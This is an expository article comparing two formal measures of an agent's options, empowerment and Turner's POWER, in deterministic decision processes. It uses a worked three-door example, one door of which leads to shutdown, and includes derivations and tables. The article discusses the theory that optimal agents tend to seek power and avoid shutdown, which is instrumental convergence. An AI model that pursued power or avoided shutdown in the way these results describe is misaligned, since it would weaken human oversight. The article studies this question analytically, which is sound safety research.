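# Counting reachable states versus averaging the best random reward: two measures of an agent's options in deterministic environments

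## Deterministic environments, reachable states and random goals

Empowerment and average optimal value are two formal measures of how many options, or how much power, an agent has in a given situation. If an agent can choose between a door that leads to 4 possible outcomes and one that leads to 64, and an observer does not know what the agent wants, both measures bear on how much more the second door is worth to the agent.

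*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a general guide to behaviour for animals and robots. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so 64 outcomes score 6 bits and 4 outcomes score 2. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) proposed average optimal value, which depends on how good the best reachable outcome is for a randomly chosen goal. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, the best of 64 is only modestly better than the best of 4. Both measures rank the larger set of outcomes higher, but by different amounts, which matters when the agent must give something up to get the larger set.

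### States, actions and reachable sets

Both measures apply to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. In a *deterministic environment*, each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. A graph can represent such an environment, with a dot for each state and an arrow for each move.

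The running example is a fork with three doors. In its first step, the agent picks a door and moves to its doorway. In its second, it moves to one of the states beyond. The shutdown door leads to a single state, in which the agent is off for good. The 4-state door leads to four states, and the 64-state door leads to sixty-four. No state lies behind more than one door, so the graph has 73 states: the fork, three doorways and 69 end points.

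All 69 end points are *terminal states*. Once the agent enters one, it stays there at every later time step. Shutdown has the same form as the other 68, and the graph does not mark it as bad.

A terminal state is a special case of a *stayable state*, which is a state with an action that keeps the agent where it is (called a 1-cycle in the technical papers). A robot idling in the middle of a room is in a stayable state that is not terminal, since it can also drive away. The fork and the doorways are not stayable, because the agent has to move on.

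The *reachable set* of a state contains every state the agent can be in after exactly n steps, and N is the number of states in it. From the 64-state doorway, N is 64 after one or more steps. From the fork, N is 3 after one step (the doorways) and 69 after two or more.

Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent on an open grid that can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or do nothing. It can be in 5 different cells after one step and 13 after two. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, and the reachable set counts each cell once. The set includes only cells the agent can be in after exactly two steps, so without the option of doing nothing it shrinks to 9 cells, because the agent can no longer end in any of the four cells next to its starting point.

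### Rewards, discounting and optimal value

A *reward function* gives the agent a goal by assigning every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Suppose the states behind the 4-state door have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the shutdown doorway has a reward of 1, and every other state has a reward of 0. The agent can then collect 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, or wait one step longer and collect 0.9 at every step from then on.

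Which doorway the agent should prefer depends on the *discount rate* γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay. The *value* of a course of action is its total discounted reward, and the *optimal value* of a state is the highest value the agent can achieve from there. With γ at 0.5, the optimal value of the 4-state doorway is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 0.9, just below the shutdown doorway's 1. With γ at 0.9, the sum in brackets grows to 9, so the 4-state doorway's optimal value rises to 8.1, while the shutdown doorway's is still 1. The agent should prefer the 4-state doorway when γ is above about 0.53.

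Turner calls an agent *farsighted* when its γ is close to 1. For a farsighted agent at the fork, the reward it collects in the doorway hardly affects its return, which depends almost entirely on the terminal state it ends up in.

This way of writing down a goal assigns reward to single moments and adds it up over time. An agent that cares about the order in which things happen therefore fits the model only if the states record that order. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the assumption of separable, discounted rewards as a limit of earlier theorems about power-seeking. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent may assign any utility to the final outcomes. For a farsighted agent in front of the three doors, the two set-ups are nearly equivalent.

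### Averaging over unknown goals

An observer who knows the reward function doesn't need a measure of options, because they can compute the optimal value of each doorway and compare. For an observer who doesn't know it, the number of states is sometimes enough to compare the doors. If the 64 states included the 4, the larger door would serve every goal at least as well as the smaller one, leaving aside any difference between the doorways. But the doors in the example lead to separate sets of states. An agent whose favourite state is one of the 4 does better at the 4-state door, and an agent that wants above all to be off does best at the shutdown door. Since no door is best for every goal, the observer has to ask how the doors compare on average across the goals the agent might have.

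That requires deciding which goals to include and how much weight to give each. The simplest choice is *independent random state rewards*, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, X (the draws are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). X might be uniform, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. One draw for every state makes one reward function. The average optimal value of a state is the mean of its optimal value over reward functions drawn this way.

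Tarsney explains why random goals can reasonably represent ignorance about what an agent wants. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should not favor any outcome, so swapping utilities between outcomes should not change the probabilities. He calls a distribution with this property *symmetric*. The observer also should not rule out any utility function in advance, so every region of possible utility functions with positive volume should have positive probability, a condition he calls *regularity*. Uniform i.i.d. rewards satisfy both conditions.

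Drawing the rewards independently also assumes more than ignorance requires. An observer might be sure that the agent wants one particular state and is indifferent among the rest, but have no idea which state it is. This observer treats all states alike, yet the rewards are not independent, because finding the valuable state determines the reward of every other state.

The "identical" half of the assumption is also questionable, because it gives shutdown the same chance of a high reward as any other state. That would be odd for a machine built to do a job. A later version of Turner's paper concedes more generally that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an observer does have prior information.

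Both measures depend on the number of separate states, so they also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller splits shutdown into ten states, according to where in the room the robot came to rest, the shutdown door leads to ten outcomes with ten independent rewards, even though few real goals would depend on where the robot stopped.

Averaging gives every state a number, so it can rank any two doors. That ranking depends partly on the environment and partly on the choice of X and the independence of the draws. Without such a choice, one cannot expect a complete ranking. Tarsney proves that no goal useful for a wide range of final ends, including power, ranks all of an agent's possible options. This limits how much one can predict about an agent from the usefulness of power alone.

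### Where the two measures come from

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function for each task. Klyubin and colleagues devised empowerment because they wanted a single function that would suit any organism or robot and not depend on a particular goal. They noticed that different creatures seem to strive for situations in which they could do many things. Money gives people this range of options, as high status does for chimpanzees. In the board game Othello, players improved markedly once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

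Counting moves is not quite right, however, because different moves may have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, gives the example of a reader who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the page now showing matters, but different results if everything the reader sees and feels along the way matters too. Both papers count only differences that the agent's own sensors register, and use information theory to measure them as the most information that a choice of actions can convey to a later sensor reading. In the deterministic environments considered here, the sensor registers the whole state, so distinct readings correspond to distinct states.

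*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the first years of this work, illustrates the motive with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, and they decide this without considering each life they might lead with or without it. The survey calls what they value "preparedness". The definition of empowerment does not include goals or rewards.

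Average optimal value grew out of an argument about AI safety. Several writers, including Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, had claimed that very different goals would push a capable AI system towards similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics such as Steven Pinker replied that the urge to power is a human peculiarity that a machine need not share. Turner wanted to treat the dispute mathematically. He took power to be the ability to achieve goals in general and formalised it as optimal value averaged over random reward functions. He then rescaled the average and left out the reward of the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and called the result POWER. Later versions, written with co-authors up to 2021, extended the main theorems beyond i.i.d. rewards.

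Scholars still disagree over what those theorems establish about real systems. Tarsney discusses two recent critics. David Thorstad argues that the results do not strongly support fears of catastrophe, while Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate aims are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney himself concludes that the claim about power contains an element of truth.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) want an AI system to protect and increase the power of the people around it without knowing their goals. They reject empowerment for this purpose, arguing that it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and replace it with a measure built from the probability that a person can bring about each of many possible goals. Their measure is still a logarithm. One of their axioms requires that a person's power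 over two worlds that never interact equal the sum of the powers over each. The combinations of goals multiply, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum. So a measure can start from goals, as Turner's does, and still grow with the number of options in the way that empowerment does.

### Measuring power and pursuing it

A measure of power assigns a number to a state, and an agent can be in a high-scoring state without caring about the number. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do. To compute it for the 64-state doorway, we imagine that the agent is equally likely to step into any of the 64 states beyond, though it will actually step into only one of them, for its own reasons.

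An agent that *maximises* either power measure heads for the 64-state door at the fork. It would stay in the doorway if it could, but it has to move on, and any further step leaves it with a single state for good. Such an agent can serve its owner poorly because, as Salge and colleagues point out, it will not seek out the state its owner wants if that state offers little empowerment. An agent can also maximise power other than its own, as in Heitzig and Potham's design, where the power belongs to the humans.

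An agent that optimises a single reward function values options only for what they lead to. If it is farsighted, it finds the best of the 69 terminal states, goes through the door that leads to it and stays there, even if that state is shutdown. Average optimal value describes such agents across all the goals they might have, and no such agent needs to have any interest in power.

In many cases, most such agents will choose the *power-seeking action*, the one that leads to the state scoring higher on the measure, but the definition does not guarantee this. A later version of Turner's paper gives a small counterexample. One action leads to a state from which the agent can settle in any of three stayable states, and the other leads to a state from which it can settle in only two of them. With uniform rewards and a farsighted agent, the first action has the higher average best reward, 3/4 against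 2/3. Yet it is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a longer route to the best state.

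## Empowerment as the logarithm of the number of reachable states

Klyubin and colleagues took the definition of empowerment from the mathematical theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets a signal that may differ from it. They treated an agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its later sensor reading as the received one. An agent can send many different messages if it can steer the world into many different states, and none if its actions make no difference.

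### Information and channel capacity

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from four equally likely outcomes has 2, and an outcome that is certain has 0. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p), and the entropy H is the average surprise. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

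*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For a sequence of actions A and the state S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once an observer knows the actions. Suppose an agent has two buttons. If both open the same door, knowing which one it pressed reveals nothing about the result, and the mutual information is 0. If they open different doors and the agent presses each half the time, it is 1 bit.

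Mutual information also depends on the agent's habits. If the buttons open different doors but the agent always presses the left one, the result is certain in advance and the mutual information is 0, even though the agent could have pressed the other. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce.

The *n-step empowerment* of a state is the channel capacity from sequences of n actions to the state the agent is in after the last of them:

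E_n(s) = max I(A; S), starting from s,

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on the sequences. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance. In a noisy environment this can understate its influence, because an agent that watches what happens can adjust its later actions. In a deterministic environment nothing is lost, because an agent that knows the environment can work out every intermediate state before it starts.

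### The deterministic case

In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions determine the final state. Knowing both leaves no uncertainty about it, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information is H(S), the entropy of the final state. The remaining problem is to find the distribution over action sequences that maximizes this entropy.

If the agent can reach N states, the entropy cannot exceed log2 N. Entropy is the average of log2(1/p) over the possible final states, where p is the probability of each state. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the entropy is at most log2 of the average of 1/p. That average is the sum of p × (1/p) over the states with nonzero probability. Each term is 1 and there are at most N of them, so the average is at most N.

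The agent can attain this limit. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the construction: for each reachable state, pick one action sequence that leads there, and choose among these N sequences with equal probability. Every reachable state then has probability 1/N, and the entropy is exactly log2 N. Therefore

E_n(s) = log2 N.

The shutdown doorway leads to one state, so its empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits. The 4-state doorway has 2 bits and the 64-state doorway has 6, for any n of 1 or more. All 69 terminal states have 0 bits, because an agent in one of them can only stay there. The fork has log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, for one step, and log2 69, or about 6.11 bits, for two or more. The five states behind the two smaller doorways therefore add only about 0.11 bits to the 6 bits from the largest doorway.

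### What one more bit means

Each doubling of N, the number of reachable states, adds one bit of empowerment, so going from 4 states to 8 adds as much as going from 64 to 128. A single extra state adds less when the agent can already reach many. A second state adds 1 bit, while a sixty-fifth adds about 0.02 bits. Empowerment still has no upper limit as N grows.

A logarithm is a natural choice because it makes empowerment add up across the separate things an agent can control. Suppose the agent has time to set every switch on a panel of light switches on or off as it likes. One switch gives 2 states, two give 4, and k independent switches give 2^k, so the agent's empowerment is k bits. Six switches give 64 states, as in the doorway example. Twenty give more than a million states but only 20 bits. Each switch adds one bit, whether or not any goal depends on it.

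In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found 5-step empowerment between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which corresponds to about 11 reachable cells in the most confined position and 46 in the best one. The difference of roughly 2 bits means about four times as many reachable cells.

### Many routes to the same state

The number of action sequences is usually much larger than the number of states they lead to. On the open grid, the 25 two-step sequences end in only 13 cells, and some cells are reached by more sequences than others.

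| Final cell | Number of such cells | Sequences leading to each | Chance of each if all 25 sequences are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Next to the start | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Diagonal from the start | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 4% |

An agent that picks one of the 25 sequences at random ends up back where it started a fifth of the time. Its final position has an entropy of about 3.54 bits, below the achievable maximum of log2 13, or 3.70 bits.

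*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) derives the weights that close this gap in an appendix on path counting. Each sequence is weighted by 1 divided by the number of sequences that end in the same state. The five sequences that lead back to the start get 1/5 each, and the single sequence to a far cell gets 1. The weights for each final cell then sum to 1, so all 25 weights sum to 13, the number of reachable cells. The logarithm of that sum is the empowerment.

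Additional routes to a state the agent can already reach therefore don't increase its empowerment. Over five steps, the agent has 3,125 action sequences but can reach only 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. If every sequence led to a different state, its empowerment would be 11.6 bits.

Empowerment counts each reachable state once, however many routes lead to it. This suits a count of outcomes, but it ignores how easily the agent could lose access to each one. A room with ten doors counts the same as a room with one, although a single blocked doorway could cut off the second room.

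### What the sensors can distinguish

Merging action sequences with the same result requires deciding which results count as the same. Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of this decision by adding a box to the open grid. The agent can push the box by walking into it. If the agent's sensor registers only its own position, its 5-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. If the sensor also registers the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. It rises because outcomes that differ only in the box's position now count as different.

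When the box is fixed in place, a sensor for it does not change empowerment. Empowerment falls slightly near the box, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths.

Finer sensors do not always make the measure more informative. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has taken. Every sequence then ends in a different sensor state, so an agent with five actions has n × log2 5 bits of empowerment everywhere, and the measure gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. A similar problem arises when position is continuous. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) point out in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that distinct actions will usually lead to at least slightly different positions, which gives every state the maximum score. They add a little random noise to represent limited precision, so that outcomes too close together no longer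 count as fully distinct.

### Greedy maximisation

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes the greedy strategy, in which an agent computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and takes the action that leads to the highest. In a deterministic environment, the agent moves to the state with the largest reachable set, so at the fork it chooses the 64-state doorway. It would make the same choice without the logarithm, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the counts.

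The strategy is greedy because the agent considers only the next state's score, even though that score reflects options n steps further on. The choice of n can affect which state the agent chooses. Mohamed and Rezende mention an alternative in which the agent treats empowerment as a reward and plans to collect as much of it as possible over time.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tested the greedy strategy in a small simulated world inspired by Minecraft. The world measured 5 × 6 × 5 blocks, and a stream of lava divided it into two parts. The agent started in the smaller part. Its twelve actions included moving, picking up a block and placing one. If it came next to lava, it died, and its movement commands had no effect from then on.

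The agent used 15-step empowerment. Twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so the agent sampled 1,000 at random from each possible next state and counted the different locations where they ended. It had an exact model of the world but no goal of crossing the lava and no penalty for dying.

In the run presented as representative, the agent built a bridge within 50 turns. It typically took an earth block that was one block away from the lava, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger part. Nearly all the agents began by building a bridge, and their behaviour varied more afterwards. The count covered only the agent's own locations, so moving a block was useful only if it changed where the agent could go. The agent needed no separate rule to avoid death, because a dead agent can reach only one location and so has 0 bits of empowerment.

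The result depends on some of the agent's sampled sequences crossing the stream. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues later noted that random sampling can miss a bridge if only a few very specific sequences cross it, so they developed a more directed search. Sampling also tends to find states that can be reached by many routes, so the estimate partly reflects the security that the exact count ignores. The 2014 paper treats this as an advantage.

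### A motivation without a goal

Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent because its definition includes no reward, and they compare this kind of motivation to pain. Pain makes an animal pull away from a fire without calculating the danger to its survival. Empowerment is meant to be a more general substitute for that calculation, one that still works if the animal's body changes or it faces a problem its ancestors never met.

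The designer can still influence which states the agent seeks by choosing what to count, though this is not the same as choosing a goal. According to the survey, giving an agent a location sensor is a good way to make it concentrate on changing its location, and the lava experiment counted only locations.

The survey also makes a stronger claim, the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, that seeking empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick who, not knowing where the ball will go, stands in the middle of the goal. The claim does not follow from the definition of empowerment, and the survey presents it as a hypothesis that its simulations illustrate but do not settle.

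Ji and colleagues give a partial answer. They use a version of empowerment in which the agent can react as it goes and the episode ends at a random time. For finite environments with independent, normally distributed random rewards that favour no state, they prove that higher mutual information between the agent's behaviours and its future states raises a lower bound on the average reward it can obtain by picking the best behaviour. Because this is only a lower bound, a state with higher empowerment can still offer a lower average reward, as happens in one of their examples, which involves chance. They conclude that the hypothesis is not true in general for current formulations.

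Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the same formula for empowerment, log2 N, and conjectures that some function of empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER in deterministic environments with a terminal state. The reasoning is that an agent that can reach N states can at least choose the one with the highest reward.

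## The expected best of several random rewards

The value of being able to reach N states depends on the expected highest reward among them. When the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, calculating this expected maximum is a standard problem in statistics. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2018) solves it for a hiring committee that interviews several candidates and picks the best. The same calculation gives the value of a doorway with N terminal states beyond it.

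### The distribution of the best draw

Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw from X is at most x. The best of N draws is at most x only if every one of them is. Because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(best of N ≤ x) = F(x)^N.

For a reward that is uniform between 0 and 1, F(x) is x, so a single state has a 10% chance of a reward above 0.9. The chance that the best of four states has a reward above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. For the best of sixty-four, it is 99.9%.

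The *best-of-N value* is the mean of this distribution. Differentiating F(x)^N gives the density of the best draw, N F(x)^(N−1) f(x), where f is the density of a single draw. The factor N appears because any of the N draws could be the best one, and F(x)^(N−1) is the probability that all the others fall below it. Multiplying by x and integrating gives

best-of-N value = ∫ x N F(x)^(N−1) f(x) dx.

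If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, f(x) is 1 and the expected best of N rewards is the integral of N x^N from 0 to 1, which equals N/(N+1). This gives 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four.

The result also follows without calculus. N random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/(N+1). The last gap is the distance from the highest point to 1, so the highest point lies on average at 1 − 1/(N+1) = N/(N+1).

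The multiplication works even if the states have different reward distributions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with three states, two with uniform rewards and one whose distribution function is x². The product is x · x² · x = x⁴, the same as for four uniform draws, so the expected best reward is 4/5. The non-uniform state counts as two uniform ones because x² is the distribution function of the better of two uniform draws.

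### What another state adds

With uniform rewards, going from N states to N + 1 raises the best-of-N value by

(N+1)/(N+2) − N/(N+1) = 1/((N+1)(N+2)).

The second state adds 1/6, the fifth adds 1/30 and the sixty-fifth adds 1/4,290. Doubling the number of states adds

2N/(2N+1) − N/(N+1) = N/((N+1)(2N+1)),

which is close to 1/(2N) when N is large. Each doubling then adds about half as much as the one before it, whereas every doubling adds a full bit of empowerment.

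| States N | Empowerment, log2 N (bits) | Best-of-N value, uniform rewards | Gain in value from one more state | Gain in value from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.941 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.985 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Going from 1 state to 4 adds 2 bits of empowerment and 0.3 to the best-of-N value. Going from 64 to 1,024 adds 4 bits but only 0.014 to the value. The best-of-N value levels off towards a ceiling, which is called *saturation*.

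Saturation matters most when adding options uses resources. Skufca and ben-Avraham's committee should keep adding candidates as long as the next one is expected to improve the best by more than an interview costs. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and an interview costs 0.01 on the same scale, the committee should stop after nine candidates, because the ninth adds an expected 1/90 and the tenth would add only 1/110. For small costs, the best number of interviews is roughly the square root of 1 divided by the cost, so cutting the cost by a factor of 100 justifies only about ten times as many interviews. An agent that valued bits of empowerment would respond more strongly. With N states, one more adds about 1.44/N bits, so if the gain needed to justify a state fell by a factor of 100, about 100 times as many states would be worth having.

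### From average optimal value to POWER

The committee chooses once, but an agent in a Markov decision process collects reward at every step. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the co-authored successor to Turner's paper on farsighted agents, therefore start from optimal value. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, with all rewards between two fixed limits, and let γ lie strictly between 0 and 1. The average optimal value of a state s is

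V*_D(s, γ) = E[V*_R(s, γ)],

where V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

Turner and colleagues identify two problems with using this number as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot control. Suppose the shutdown doorway's reward is always 1, while all other rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, the discount weights on all later steps sum to 1, so the shutdown doorway has an average optimal value of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the 4-state doorway has 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The shutdown doorway scores higher even though an agent there has no choice about what follows.

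The other problem is that average optimal value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. With uniform rewards, the average optimal value of the shutdown state rises from 5 to 50, although the agent has no more options.

POWER corrects for both:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

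Subtracting R(s) removes the starting reward. The later rewards have discount weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards, in the same units as a single reward. With γ at 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the example with the known doorway reward, the shutdown doorway has a POWER of 0.5 and the 4-state doorway has 0.8.

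The formula divides by γ because the first reward it counts is one step away. Without this division, the weights would sum to γ instead of 1, and POWER would shrink to zero as γ approaches zero. Turner and colleagues prove an equivalent formula that makes this easier to see. For each reward function, it multiplies the optimal value of the best next state by 1 − γ, and then it averages the results over reward functions.

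POWER excludes only the reward for the first moment in s. If the agent can stay in s, the reward it collects there at later steps still counts. For example, suppose an agent can either stay in its current state or move to a second state and stay there. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 2/3, the best-of-2 value, because it can settle in either state from the next step onwards.

When rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same expected starting reward. POWER subtracts this from each state's average optimal value and multiplies the result by (1−γ)/γ, so at any fixed γ it ranks states in the same order as average optimal value. Subtracting the starting reward can change the order only when some states have higher expected rewards than others, as in the doorway example.

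### A doorway to N terminal states

For a state that is one step from N terminal states, and from nothing else, POWER is exactly the best-of-N value. Call the rewards of the terminal states R1 to RN. If the agent goes to terminal state i, it collects Ri at every step from the next one onwards, which is worth γRi/(1−γ) in total. It does best by choosing the highest of the N rewards, so

V*_R(s, γ) = R(s) + (γ/(1−γ)) × max(R1, …, RN).

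Subtracting R(s) from the optimal value and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ leaves max(R1, …, RN), whose average over independent draws is the best-of-N value. Because γ cancels out, POWER in such a state does not depend on how much the agent discounts future rewards.

With uniform rewards, the three doorways compare as follows:

| Doorway | Terminal states | Empowerment (bits) | POWER at every γ |
|---|---|---|---|
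| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 4-state | 4 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 64-state | 64 | 6 | 64/65 ≈ 0.985 |

The 4-state doorway is closer to shutdown than to the 64-state doorway in empowerment, but closer to the 64-state doorway in POWER, where it is 0.185 below that doorway and 0.3 above shutdown.

The cancellation depends on the terminal states being one step away. If the agent has to pass through one extra state before it reaches the 64-state doorway, the doorway's own reward becomes part of its future. The agent still has the same 64 options, but it has no control over the step before them, so its POWER in the extra state is (1−γ) × 0.5 + γ × 0.985, or about 0.936 when γ is 0.9.

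The result also assumes that the agent finds the best state. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would lead a reader to buy a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They illustrate the problem with an environment that offers an astronomical number of actions. Half of the initial actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. From the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to one terminal state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

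An agent that explores at random will soon discover three of the five terminal states but almost certainly miss the other two, each of which is reached by only a single action. If the agent is farsighted and rewards are uniform, its highest possible average reward from the start is 3/4, the best-of-3 value, whereas an agent that knew all the actions would average 5/6. Limited knowledge also changes which side is more attractive. The left is worth 2/3 to both agents, but the right is worth only 1/2 to the agent with limited knowledge and 3/4 to the fully informed one. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function instead of the optimal one.

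An agent can also know all its options and misjudge them. Skufca and ben-Avraham consider a committee that chooses among candidates using unreliable interviews. If the candidates' quality and the errors in judging it are both normally distributed with the same spread, the chosen candidate is on average about 71% as far above the mean as the one the committee would choose with perfect interviews.

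### Bounds for every state

Most states are not one step from a set of terminal states, and their POWER can be harder to calculate. Turner and colleagues prove a general upper limit:

POWER_D(s, γ) ≤ E[highest reward of any state in the environment].

An agent cannot collect more than the highest reward in the environment at any step, and POWER is a weighted average over steps, so it cannot exceed that reward. This limit holds for any bounded distribution of reward functions, including those in which the rewards depend on each other. A state's POWER reaches this limit if the agent can move from there to every state in one step and can stay in any of them.

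For independent rewards, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a chain of tighter bounds. If X is a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, then

0 < E[X] ≤ POWER ≤ U ≤ best-of-M value < 1,

where M is the number of states in the whole environment. The lower bound, E[X], is the reward that an agent averages when it has no choices. U is what the agent would average if, at each step t, it could be in the best of all the states it can reach in exactly t steps. It is the weighted average of the corresponding best-of-N values, with a weight of (1−γ)γ^(t−1) on step t.

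An agent at a doorway can always follow this ideal path, because it stays in the first terminal state it enters. The doorway's POWER therefore equals U. At the fork, the best doorway may not lead to the best terminal state, so the agent sometimes has to choose between them. If γ is 0.9 and rewards are uniform, U is 0.1 × 3/4 + 0.9 × 69/70, or about 0.962. An agent that always heads for the best terminal state, regardless of the doorway's reward, averages 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 69/70, or about 0.937. The fork's POWER lies between these two values.

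The example has 73 states, so no state in it can have a POWER above 73/74, or about 0.986. The 64-state doorway is already within 0.002 of this limit. Letting the agent step from that doorway to any of the 73 states and stay there would therefore raise the doorway's POWER by less than 0.002, but its empowerment by about 0.19 bits.

The thesis's conjectured lower bound based on empowerment is much looser, because it counts the best-of-N value at only one future step and the average reward at every other step. For the 64-state doorway with γ at 0.9, this lower bound on POWER is about 0.55.

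### Why the value levels off

The expected best reward saturates because rewards are assumed to be bounded. If c is the highest reward that X can produce, the best of N draws never exceeds c, and its mean cannot fall as N grows. The mean also approaches c. For any level below c, a single draw has some positive probability p of exceeding it, so all N draws miss it with probability (1−p)^N, which shrinks towards zero. The same argument works on any scale. If rewards are uniform between −100 and 100, the expected best of 64 draws is about 97, which is still 98.5% of the way from the bottom of the range to the top.

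Turner and colleagues build this assumption into the definition of POWER to ensure that the average optimal value exists, but a weaker one would be enough. With finitely many states and γ below 1, the average also exists for normally distributed rewards, which have no upper limit and for which the best-of-N value keeps growing as N increases. The ceiling on POWER therefore results from which goals the definition allows and is not a finding about how much options are worth.

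Bounded rewards put a ceiling on the best-of-N value, but they don't determine how many states it takes to get close to it. Suppose each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, as might happen for an agent with very demanding goals. The best-of-N value is then 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 0.004 for 4 states, 0.062 for 64 and 0.64 for 1,024. Going from 4 states to 64 multiplies this value by more than 15, while empowerment only triples.

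## When the two measures rank states alike, and how averaging reverses them

In the doorway example, empowerment and POWER rank the three doorways in the same order. Empowerment and average optimal value also rank all states identically in any deterministic environment where the agent collects reward only in the state it reaches after exactly n steps, and where the rewards are independent draws from one non-constant distribution X with a finite mean. Under these conditions, both measures strictly increase with N, the number of reachable states.

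### Why the rankings match

Empowerment rises with N. Average optimal value here equals the best-of-N value times a discount factor that is the same for every starting state. We still need to show that adding one more state always raises the best-of-N value.

An extra state never lowers the best reward, and it raises it whenever the new reward beats all the others. Because X is not constant, there is some level a such that a single draw can land on either side of it: it is at most a with probability F(a) and above a with probability 1 − F(a), and both are positive. The chance that N states all have rewards of at most a while the new one has a reward above a is

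F(a)^N × (1 − F(a)),

which is positive however large N is. The expected best reward therefore rises with every added state, though perhaps by very little. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the eleventh state adds only 1/2,048.

A greedy agent therefore makes the same choice with either measure. For example, the agent that bridged the lava stream would have made the same moves if it had assigned a random reward to each location and scored each state by the expected highest reward among the locations it counted from that state.

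If the agent also collects reward along the way, or if some states tend to have higher rewards than others, N alone no longer determines average optimal value.

### The formula for uniform rewards

With rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, one measure can be computed directly from the other. Let E be the empowerment in bits, so that N = 2^E. Substituting this into N/(N+1) and dividing top and bottom by 2^E gives

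best-of-N value = N/(N+1) = 1/(1 + 2^(−E)).

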